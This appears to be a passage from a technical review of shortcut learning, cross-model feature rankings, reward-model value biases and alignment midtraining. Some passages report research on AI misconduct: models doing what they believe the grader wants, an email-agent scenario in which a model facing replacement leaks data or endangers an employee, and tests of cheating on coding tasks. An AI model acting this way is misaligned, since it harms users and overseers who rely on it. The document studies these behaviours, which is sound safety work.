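The cue never appeared on maths questions during training, so the penalty never applied directly to the combination tested. The agent may have learned to judge whether a question needs a search, or just to search less. Results on factual questions would help separate these explanations, but the published results for the penalty cover only maths.

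Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily stop a model from following a cue, even when the cue causes mistakes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found an example in the training data for Tulu 3. In one maths collection, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths collections. About 65% of the answers in that collection used sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tulu 3 couldn't run sympy, so it sometimes made up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths questions, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The effect remained in the final model, after DPO and reinforcement learning on maths.

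Suppressing one shortcut can also lead a model to rely on another. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that suppressing a model's reliance on particular words during safety training shifted it towards formatting cues, until a further measure reduced its reliance on those too.

### When a labelling contest can replace a behaviour test

A labelling contest is a reasonable first test for SFT and DPO. It needs only one letter per text and no judge, and on well-separated pairs the trained behaviour later followed the feature that won the contest. If a shortcut clearly wins, the developer has good reason to change the data before training any behaviour on it.

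A win for the intended feature is less reassuring, because labelling with the neutral letters X and Y removes any association between a cue and an action. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the web-index line and the notebook header were both short strings at the start of a question, and both predicted the factual questions perfectly. Yet the web-index line raised needless searches on school maths by 39.2 points, and the notebook header raised them by 0.5. Nobody has run these two cues in a labelling contest, but there is no obvious reason to expect a contest over arbitrary letters to reveal such a difference.

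Some competing rules can't be put into a grid of texts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model acts on what it believes its grader wants or on what it believes users or developers want. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on synthetic documents that described these preferences differently, then compared how the copies behaved. Because the copies differed in what they believed, the prompt could stay the same. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, often did what they believed the grader wanted.

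If the trained model will take actions, the developer should also test those actions by giving the model the same tasks with and without the suspected cue. The test should count refusals, searches or other actions as well as correct answers.

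## Whether the ranking holds in other model families

Almost everything so far about feature strength comes from one model, Qwen3-1.7B. If its ranking of features did not hold in other models, a developer could not use it to predict what they would learn from ambiguous data. The experimenters compared it with rankings from four other models. The probe rankings were almost identical, and the fine-tuning rankings were similar.

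### Rankings from four other models

| Model | Differences from Qwen3-1.7B | Probe ranking | Fine-tuning ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Size | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | Size | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Size, family, tokeniser and pretraining corpus | 0.98–0.99 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Size, family, tokeniser and pretraining corpus | 0.98–0.99 | 0.87 |

Each figure is the Spearman correlation between that model's ranking and the ranking from Qwen3-1.7B, with the same kind of classifier in both. To calculate it, number the features from strongest to weakest in each model, and take the difference d between each feature's two positions. With n features, the correlation is

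1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose two models rank five features in the same order, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With 37 features, a correlation of 0.86 means that a feature typically moves five or six places between two models, while 0.98 means that it moves about two.

The close agreement between probes is not very surprising, because a probe follows the feature that shifts the average activations more, and leetspeak changes nearly every word regardless of the model. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so fine-tuned models can differ more than probes can.

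The advantage of the decision token appears in other models too. The experimenters trained decision-token probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and compared their rankings with the fine-tuning ranking from Qwen3-1.7B. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.89, against 0.65 to 0.71 for probes that average over the passage. A decision-token probe on one of these models predicts how Qwen3-1.7B responds to fine-tuning about as well as fine-tuning that other model does. The published figures don't show whether a probe on Llama predicts the results of fine-tuning Llama, which a developer would more often want to know.

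### The chance that one pair changes winner

A developer with a suspected shortcut usually cares about one pair of features, and a rank correlation doesn't directly give the chance that this pair has the same winner in another model. A rough estimate is possible if the strengths in the two models follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, a Spearman correlation ρ corresponds to an ordinary correlation r, and r gives the share of pairs whose order differs between the models:

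r = 2 × sin(πρ/6)

share that change winner = arccos(r)/π

For ρ = 0.86, r is 0.87 and the share is 16%. The share is 6% for ρ = 0.98, 12% for ρ = 0.92 and 19% for ρ = 0.82.

Most of the changes would occur in pairs with nearly equal strengths. The next table sorts the pairs by the gap between their strengths in Qwen3-1.7B and applies the same assumption to a model with a correlation of 0.86.

| Gap in Qwen3-1.7B | Pairs that change winner |
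|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 39% |
| Second quarter | 20% |
| Third quarter | 6% |
| Largest quarter | Under 1% |

These percentages are illustrations, because the experimenters did not publish how many pairs changed winner. But they suggest that if a shortcut wins by a wide margin in a test on a small model, it will probably win in the larger model too, while a narrow win is weak evidence about any other model.

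Some winners would change even if the model stayed the same, as a few did when the experimenters switched to the chat format or retrained on a near tie. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the models, the experimenters would have to rank the features twice in Qwen3-1.7B, with different random seeds, and correlate the two rankings. They have not published such a baseline. If it were 0.93, for example, a correlation of 0.92 between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B would mean that the two models hardly differ.

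### One hundred pairs

The comparisons between models used 100 pairs of features instead of all 663. Each of the 37 features therefore appeared in five or six pairs on average, compared with about 36 in the full set. Strengths fitted to so few pairs are noisy, and noise tends to lower a correlation, so the models may agree somewhat more than the measured fine-tuning correlations indicate.

It is also unclear how many features the comparisons covered. The experimenters reported the correlations as results for all 37 features, but listed the comparison between models among the checks that used only their original 21. This matters because adding the 16 later features lowered the agreement between probes and fine-tuning, and it might also lower the agreement between models. The decision-token comparison covered all 37. The experimenters also mentioned testing six other models, but they gave correlations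 for only these four and separate results for a fifth.

They described the confidence intervals as wide but did not publish them. A standard approximation that treats the features as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.93 for Llama's 0.86 if there were 37 features, and 0.64 to 0.95 if there were 21. With 37 features, the interval is 0.83 to 0.96 for Qwen3-8B and 0.65 to 0.91 for Qwen3-32B. These intervals overlap, so even the largest difference in the fine-tuning column could be partly chance. The differences may be more certain than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models ran the same contests, but checking that would require the results for individual pairs.

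### Family, tokeniser and corpus

The experimenters presented Llama as a test of a different family and tokeniser, and OLMo as a test of a different pretraining corpus, but each differs from Qwen3 in family, tokeniser and corpus. If one had disagreed sharply with Qwen3-1.7B, the experimenters could not have told which difference was responsible. Both broadly agreed with it, which suggests that no combination of these differences drastically reorders the features.

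The tokenisers differ less than their separate names suggest, because all three developers built on cl100k, OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes starting from cl100k and adding Chinese characters and words, and some from other languages. Meta combined 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tokeniser with 28,000 for other languages, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the additions did not change how the tokeniser splits English. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) confirms that Llama 3's tokeniser builds on OpenAI's by examining its merges, the rules for joining short pieces into longer ones. Llama 3 keeps GPT-3.5's list and adds 27,744 merges, mostly for non-English text and code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the Allen Institute also borrowed cl100k's vocabulary and its rules for splitting text.

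The tokenisers therefore split English passages in almost the same way, except for numbers. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while OLMo 2 uses GPT-4's rules, which keep up to three digits together. The year 1812 is therefore four tokens in Qwen3 and two in OLMo 2, which could make the "exact numbers" feature slightly more prominent in Qwen3. The tokenisers may also split Spanish passages differently, because Qwen and Llama each added tokens for other languages.

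A Mistral model would be a better test. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten vocabularies by how many tokens they share, and groups Llama 3 and OLMo 2 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mistral with GPT-2 and Google's T5. An experimenter could isolate the tokeniser's effect completely with *TokSuite* (2025), fourteen models that are identical except for their tokenisers. The OLMo 2 developers trained a similar pair of 1-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with their old tokeniser and one with the new. Their benchmark scores differed by less than one percentage point. Nobody has published feature contests for this pair or for the TokSuite models.

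The effect of the corpus is also hard to judge. Qwen3's corpus includes trillions of tokens generated by earlier Qwen models, but all three corpora probably contain much of the same public web text. The amount of pretraining can matter too, since only the most heavily pretrained RoBERTa model regularly relied on grammatical cues in the tests by Warstadt and colleagues. All the models in the Qwen3 comparison had far more pretraining than that, so differences in the amount may no longer matter for such simple features.

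Architecture hardly varies either, since all five models are dense transformers, in which every token passes through the whole network. The Qwen3 family allows a cleaner test of architecture. It includes both dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, and both types had the same pretraining data, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

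### Size may matter as much as family

Qwen3-32B has the lowest fine-tuning correlation, 0.82. It shares a family, a tokeniser and a 36-trillion-token corpus with Qwen3-1.7B but has about 19 times as many parameters. Qwen3-8B is the fairest comparison for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B because the three are close in size. The correlation is 0.05 or 0.06 lower for those two models than for Qwen3-8B, and 0.10 lower for Qwen3-32B. Belonging to the same family therefore does not guarantee that a result from a small test model will carry over to a large target model.

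Size might not be the only cause of that drop. The Qwen developers add "Base" to the names of their pretrained models and use the plain names for versions trained further as chat assistants. The experimenters reported their results under the plain names. If they used the chat versions, the models also differ in their final training. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B learned by distillation, first training on a larger model's answers and then adjusting their own predictions to match the larger model's. Qwen3-32B went through the full process of supervised training and reinforcement learning, and was one of the two teachers for the smaller models. This difference could also explain why Qwen3-8B agrees better with Qwen3-1.7B than Qwen3-32B does.

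The published correlations also all involve Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. If it is the unusual one, the larger models could agree closely with each other. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have correlations of 0.92 and 0.86 with Qwen3-1.7B on the same features, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.99. The experimenters could narrow this range without new training by correlating the rankings they already have.

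### Safety features in a larger model

The experimenters also tested the safety features against other features in Qwen3.6-27B, using the same training recipe and texts. In fine-tuning, every safety feature was stronger than in Qwen3-1.7B. Harmful advice gained the most and competed better with ordinary features, but the safety features as a group remained weak. Model size made less difference to the probes.

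One plausible reason is that a larger model is better at judging whether advice would hurt someone. This would fit the suspicion that Qwen3-1.7B follows other cues partly because it can't reliably recognise the safety features. But a larger model should also be better at spotting false claims, and lying gained much less. This may be because one false sentence is enough to make a passage deceptive, while harmful advice can run through the whole text. Testing each feature on its own in both models would show whether recognition is the bottleneck.

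The rerun changed more than the model's size. Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 release post, *Qwen3.6-27B*, describes a newer generation of model that processes images and video as well as text. According to the copy of the model card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, it has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, compared with about 152,000 in Qwen3. The card also lists Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. Any of these changes could affect how well a cue in the passage reaches the decision token.

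If a feature grows stronger with model size, testing on a small model can mislead a developer in two ways. The small model might follow a shortcut where the larger one would have recognised harmful advice, and the developer would then spend time fixing data that was good enough. The more dangerous error can occur when a shortcut is too subtle for the small model to detect, such as faint traces of the pipeline that generated the examples. The small model may then learn the intended feature while the larger one learns the shortcut.

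### Does the order belong to the models or to the texts?

These comparisons used the same passages for every model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly all of them. The rankings might be similar across models because pretraining leads the models to represent language in similar ways, or because of how the passages express the features. For example, any classifier that pools evidence over a passage would tend to favour Spanish over a lie in a single sentence. Haiku could have a similar effect if it expresses some features more heavily than others.

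Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Have people or another language model write new passages for the same features, and rank the features again in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama. If the ranking changes more with the author than with the model, much of the order comes from the texts.
- Make competing features cover the same amount of text, for instance by setting one Spanish sentence in an English passage against one false sentence in an accurate passage. If language still wins easily, its coverage can't be the whole explanation.
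- Train the probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Pretraining can't be responsible for any part of the ranking that appears there.

If the ranking depends largely on the training texts, a developer should still be able to test the actual training data on a small model, because the larger model will be trained on the same texts. Looking up two features in the published ranking would be less reliable, because the developer's examples may express those features quite differently from Haiku's.

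### The same order in different image networks

Image networks can favor cues in the same order even when they share no pretraining. Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network from random weights: a plain feedforward network, which has no built-in assumptions about images; a ResNet, which applies the same small filters across the whole image; and a Vision Transformer, which uses attention to combine image patches. These architectures differ from one another more than Qwen3, Llama and OLMo do.

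All three networks favoured colour in the drawn objects and ranked the three cues in the faces in the same order. Three cues can be ranked in six ways, so three unrelated networks would produce the same order by chance only once in 36 times. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the common order depends on the cues and not on the architecture.

This agreement supports the idea that a ranking can depend largely on the data, since the networks shared their training images and had no earlier training. But on the drawn objects, colour was so dominant in two of the networks that the results don't show whether they agreed on anything beyond the top cue. Architecture can also rule a cue out altogether, as in the star-and-moon example, where the convolutional network could not learn the location shortcut.

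### Evidence from other language models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Qwen3 contests or a comparable ranking for Gemma, Mistral or any other family. Three related experiments provide less direct evidence.

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examines which properties of a text predict the local geometry of a model's activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary. In the middle layers, the proportions of common and proper nouns and the average number of characters per token were among the five best predictors in every model tested. In the late layers, no single property was the best predictor across architectures. The feature contests show a similar pattern, in that models closely resemble each other in what shifts their activations, but less so once fine-tuning affects the answer.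 The similarity is only suggestive, because local geometry and feature strength are different measurements.

*Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on sets of 100 passages that either had or lacked a linguistic feature, then measuring how strongly each model favoured animal welfare. Training on passages with the feature raised the score above the original model's for three features in Llama and seven in Mistral. For two features, the passages that lacked the feature produced the higher score in both models. In Llama, for example, the score was 0.805 after training on assertive passages and 0.663 after training on hedged ones. Some effects therefore had the same direction in both families, but the Mistral model is also about seven times as large, so the comparison again confounds family with size.

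In the third experiment, a signal from inside one model helped select training data for a larger model in the same family, but not for a model from another family. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified features inside Google's Gemma-2-2B that become active when the model starts to translate. They then fine-tuned larger models on the 50,000 good translation examples that activated these features least. Gemma-2-9B produced unfaithful translations 0.60% of the time after this training, compared with 4.21% after training on random examples. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rates were 0.30% and 0.20%, so the selection gave no advantage. However, Llama's rate was 0.30% or lower with every selection method they tried, so there was almost no error left for the Gemma signal to reduce.

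## When the same training data teaches different base models different things

The ranking of features is similar across model families, but most of the strong features are easy to see in the text, such as Spanish or leetspeak. Values are less consistent, since reward models trained on identical preferences can score either freedom or love as the greater good, depending on the base model. Changing only the documents a model trains on before fine-tuning can also change which value it learns from ambiguous examples, although this effect is fragile and varies between families.

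### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether its scores still depend on that starting model. They used ten reward models from the public leaderboard RewardBench, six with a Llama base and four with a Gemma 2 base.

Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 questions. Half asked for the greatest thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half asked for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns, agency, which covers individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

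On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so the scores seem to reflect what the words mean and not just a general bias towards certain tokens.

The difference is moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks are roughly normally distributed, a Llama-based model would rank agency words higher than a Gemma-based model would about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

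Public reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison can't show that the base model is responsible. Christian and colleagues therefore measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each give to the same words as answers before any reward training. Both the chat versions and the purely pretrained ones already showed the pattern.

To find the words on which two models differ most, they used the score

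½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it. The log ratio on its own would be dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, and multiplying by the average probability removes these. A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 50% in Llama would score 0.48. Out of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the "greatest thing" question, at 0.50. "Love" came second from last at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

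Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small chat models, using the same data and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed constant. On a second dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and still differed from the Llama one after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too.

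In these runs, training made the models more alike. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words higher, and the Llama-based one did the same for communion words. Much of each model's initial preference survived, probably because ordinary preference data contains little about freedom versus love. This failure differs from shortcut learning, in which training creates the reliance on the wrong feature. It still matters in practice, because training against the reward model pushes a policy towards whatever scores highly.

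The evidence is limited to very short answers, and the matched runs used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters.

### One cheese dataset, two values

Llama and Gemma differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which part of a model's history matters. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) changes one part, midtraining, which is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. During this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec (the developer's description of how the model should behave) and the reasons behind it.

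In their main demonstration, Li and colleagues used fine-tuning chats in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like things that are cheap and easy to get, might like American things, or might have preferences only about cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They midtrained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

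The affordability model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The America model gave more pro-America answers to questions about politics and culture. Models with the midtraining but without the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats added to the effect. These results are averages over four training seeds.

Since both copies had the same architecture, tokeniser and original pretraining, only the added documents can explain the difference. However, Li and colleagues tested each value in its own set of domains. A direct comparison of the two values would also have included cases where they conflict, such as a choice between a cheap foreign car and an expensive American one.

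They obtained larger effects on a more practical problem. In the test scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

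### Charter against Coin

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a test in which the two motivations conflict. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading runs in an invented world of sea traders. Under the Coin rule, it picks the cheapest crew. Under the Charter, it first rules out unqualified crews and then favours those that have had the least work that year, with further rules for ties. Cost is not a factor under the Charter, so the researchers could make the two rules agree or disagree just by changing the prices.

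They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow one of the rules. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules chose the same crew. In a second version, they replaced 164 of these (2%) with assignments that followed the rule not used in midtraining. The test used only assignments where the rules disagree.

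| Midtraining documents | Choices that follow them, all examples ambiguous | Choices that follow them, 2% of examples conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

The Charter model reversed almost completely. Baines and colleagues describe the Coin model as reversing too, but 46% is closer to an even split.

The 164 conflicting examples can undo 190 million tokens of midtraining because the other 98% of the examples fit both rules and so don't favor the midtrained one. A model that follows the Charter gets all 164 wrong, and switching to Coin fixes those errors without adding any on the rest. The situation was similar for the RoBERTa models that switched from surface cues to grammar after training on data with less than 1% counterexamples.

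The conflicting examples also made the model sensitive to price. After fine-tuning on only ambiguous examples, the Charter model chose the Charter crew about equally often no matter how much more that crew cost. When the fine-tuning data included the 2% of Coin examples, the model chose the Charter crew much less often as the price difference grew.

One of the two Charter-midtrained versions chose the Charter crew 90% of the time and the other 13%. A developer who only talked to them would not have noticed this difference, because they knew the Charter's clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

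The effect of the documents also varied with the model and the training method:

- Midtraining had no effect on Gemma 3 4B at any amount tried, up to 50 million tokens, although it did affect the 12B and 27B versions. A developer who tested the documents only on the smallest model would have concluded that they don't matter.
- Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. With fine-tuning that clearly favoured the Charter, midtraining raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.
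- In a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, midtraining raised Charter choices by about 34 points after supervised fine-tuning and by about 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often discussed the Charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

Most of these conditions had only one training run, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The fall from 90% to 13% is much too large to dismiss for that reason, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B showed the same sensitivity to conflicting examples.

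### The cheese experiment in six models

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment in models from six families: Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral-Nemo and IBM's Granite. They asked whether the documents changed what the cheese chats taught, which is a narrower question than whether the documents changed the model. A model that has just trained on pages of pro-America text may become more pro-America without any cheese. If T is how strongly the model shows the value in question, the effect they wanted is the interaction

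[T(documents and cheese) − T(documents only)] − [T(cheese only) − T(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of the cheese chats on a midtrained model, and the second is their effect on an ordinary one. A positive result means the documents made the chats teach more of the value.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043 (marginal) |
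| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Asterisks mark the clearly positive results, six of the twelve. Only Granite had a clearly positive result for both values. Mistral-Nemo had the largest effect for affordability and almost none for America, while Llama had the largest for America and none for affordability.

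Even a clearly positive interaction can mean less than it appears to. In OLMo, the America documents produced weaker pro-America answers with the cheese chats than without them. The interaction can still be positive only because the chats lowered pro-America sentiment even more in the ordinary model. The documents made the drop smaller, which is not quite the result Li and colleagues had in mind.

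This reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used only one seed per condition. For Llama 3.1-8B, the original result with four seeds is probably still better evidence. The reproduction is more informative about the other model families, and it gives little reason to expect the same documents and chats to have the same effect on them.

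Two models from the same family can also differ a lot. In the email-agent scenarios, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the spec. Replacing 2% of the examples raised midtrained Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. Replacing 20% raised it to 67%, about the same as with no alignment training. Qwen3-32B did not return to its own rate from before alignment training until 80% of the examples were replaced. Midtraining still helped Qwen2.5-32B, since without it the rate was already 65% with 2% replaced.

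### Further training can remove the effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result. The researchers took three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They midtrained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on documents about AI systems that behave badly, and did not midtrain the third. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

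On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in earlier work on the same documents. On chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, often higher than the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad documents scored better on one test of concern for human wellbeing. Average scores on agentic tests, including impossible coding tasks that test whether a model cheats, did not differ significantly between the copies.

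This contradicts the cheese experiment less directly than it might seem to. The documents here told stories about AI behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues' documents explained the reasons for specific preferences that the model would later meet in fine-tuning. Reading stories about AI doesn't make a maths problem ambiguous between good and bad values, so nothing in the later training would have reinforced either. Both OpenAI and Baines and colleagues agree that midtraining can have little visible effect on behaviour after reinforcement learning. Documents seen before fine-tuning therefore seem most likely to matter when the fine-tuning is short, supervised and ambiguous.

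### Random rewards and hidden preferences

Random rewards also affect model families differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews a study in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model, may amplify existing habits, such as Qwen's reasoning in code. Another is that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the memorisation explanation by tracing the retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers in Qwen, and found no such pattern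 in Llama or OLMo. A third explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a random reward to reinforce. None of these explanations seems sufficient. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 2 also gained on newly generated problems, which it can't have memorised, but only once its midtraining had begun. When two of its checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, the later one gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Because nothing predicts a random reward, these experiments show which existing abilities training can bring out, not which cue a model learns when several fit the labels perfectly.

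Preferences hidden in number sequences pass only weakly from one model family to another. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B was told to love cats and wrote a million lists of numbers. After training on these lists, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, while Llama 3.1-8B did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), among runs where the student's preference exceeded that of every control, the target animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and by 2.5 between Pythia and OLMo. Part of the signal lies in how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues found some transfer even when teacher and student differed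 in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, but transfer through numbers was typically much stronger within one model. The difference between families was less consistent when students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers. Here too, the training data has no visible features that compete to predict the label.

### Why surface features can agree while values differ

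The kind of feature most plausibly explains the contrast. Spanish and leetspeak are in the training text, so any competent model can detect them. A statement that cream cheese is better than Brie doesn't mention affordability, so the model has to make that connection from what it already associates with cream cheese, and those associations depend on its earlier training. The Qwen3 contests are weak evidence for this too, because harmful advice, which takes some judgement to recognise, gained much more strength in a larger model than lying did. But model size and generation changed together in those contests, and nobody has compared value features across families in the same way.

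The size of the gap between two features must also matter. A rank correlation of 0.86 would allow the winner to change in perhaps one pair of features in six, mostly pairs that were already close. Charter and Coin behaved like a close pair, since the choice of documents could decide the winner and a few conflicting examples could change it. A wide gap between two values might carry over between families as well as the gap between Spanish and a single false sentence does.

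Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the study behind the Qwen3 contests, cancels any fixed bias towards one label. The reward-model scores are not corrected in this way, so they include everything inherited from the base model. When Baines and colleagues subtracted the effect of the documents alone, only half of the cheese results remained clearly positive. The choice of features also contributes to the contrast. A correlation over a whole set of features describes the typical feature, whereas Christian and colleagues chose agency and communion for closer study because Llama and Gemma differed so clearly on them. Someone who searched the Qwen3 and Llama rankings for the feature that moved furthest could report a similar contrast for surface features.

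A confounded grid of values would separate these explanations. The training examples could recommend cheap American products over expensive foreign ones, and the held-out cells could compare cheap foreign products with expensive American ones. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen learned the same value, after correction for their answers before training, the measure would explain most of the contrast. If they learned different values by wide margins, the kind of feature would explain most of it. Until somebody runs such a test, it is safer to assume that values carry over between base models less well than surface features do.

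### Deciding whether to rely on a stand-in model

Suppose a developer has tested a dataset on a small open model and wants to apply the result to a different target model. Nobody has validated a procedure for this, but the evidence supports the following steps:

1. Match the method. Use the same kind of classifier or policy on both models and train it in the same way. Probes, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can give different results.
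2. For each feature, ask whether a person could underline the words that show it. If so, continue. If the link depends on associations, memorised material or another model's hidden preferences, test the target itself.
3. Check that the stand-in can learn each feature separately from unambiguous examples. If it can't, use a more capable one.
4. Give the held-out texts to the untrained stand-in and the untrained target, in the format of the contest. If their answers already lean in different directions, training may not remove the difference. When the target is available only through an interface that hides probabilities, repeated sampling gives a rough estimate.
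5. Run the contest on the real training mixture with several seeds. A cleaned-up sample could give the wrong winner, because a few conflicting examples can decide the result. The winning margin should be much larger than the differences between seeds.
6. Repeat the contest in a second family and at a larger size, preferably close to the target's. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so agreement among published results may only be agreement among Qwen models.

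| Result | What to do about the target |
|---|---|
| A visible shortcut wins by a wide margin in both families and at both sizes | Assume that the target would learn it, and fix the data |
| The intended feature wins by a wide margin in both families and at both sizes | Proceed, with one check of the trained target on the held-out cells |
| The margin is narrow, or the seeds disagree | Make no prediction, and test the target with several seeds |
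| The families or sizes disagree | Test the target |

Concluding that a model learned the intended feature requires stronger evidence than concluding that it learned a shortcut, because wrongly concluding the former is more dangerous. For a policy, the final check should count what the target model does in the held-out cases, since the two Charter models gave similar answers about their values but made opposite choices.

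## Finding shortcut features in real data and finished models

A labelling contest needs two named features. With real data, a developer knows the intended feature but usually not its rival, and has to search for it in four steps:

1. List the cues that could separate the classes.
2. Test whether simple text statistics predict the label.
3. Build pairs of texts that differ in only one cue.
4. Measure how much the model's answer changes within each pair.

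The first two steps examine the data and show which shortcuts are available. The last two show which ones the finished model uses.

### Listing the cues

The history of the data is a good place to start. If all the positive examples came from one contractor, website or prompt template, anything distinctive about that source is a candidate shortcut.

For preference data, the toolkit *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how relevant a trait is to a dataset and how strongly the dataset favours it. Bold and italic text had a relevance of 0.60 in general data from a chatbot arena but only 0.02 in the PRISM dataset. The strength of preferences was mostly similar across the three datasets, but the arena data, unlike the other two, showed no apparent preference for more polite answers. A developer should therefore draw up a new list of possible shortcut features for each dataset.

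### Simple text statistics

In 2024, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks from surface patterns. They trained simple classifiers on counts of single words and word pairs, and on measures such as readability. These classifiers can't reason about law or causes, so they can succeed only through patterns in the wording. The researchers scored them with Cohen's kappa:

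κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

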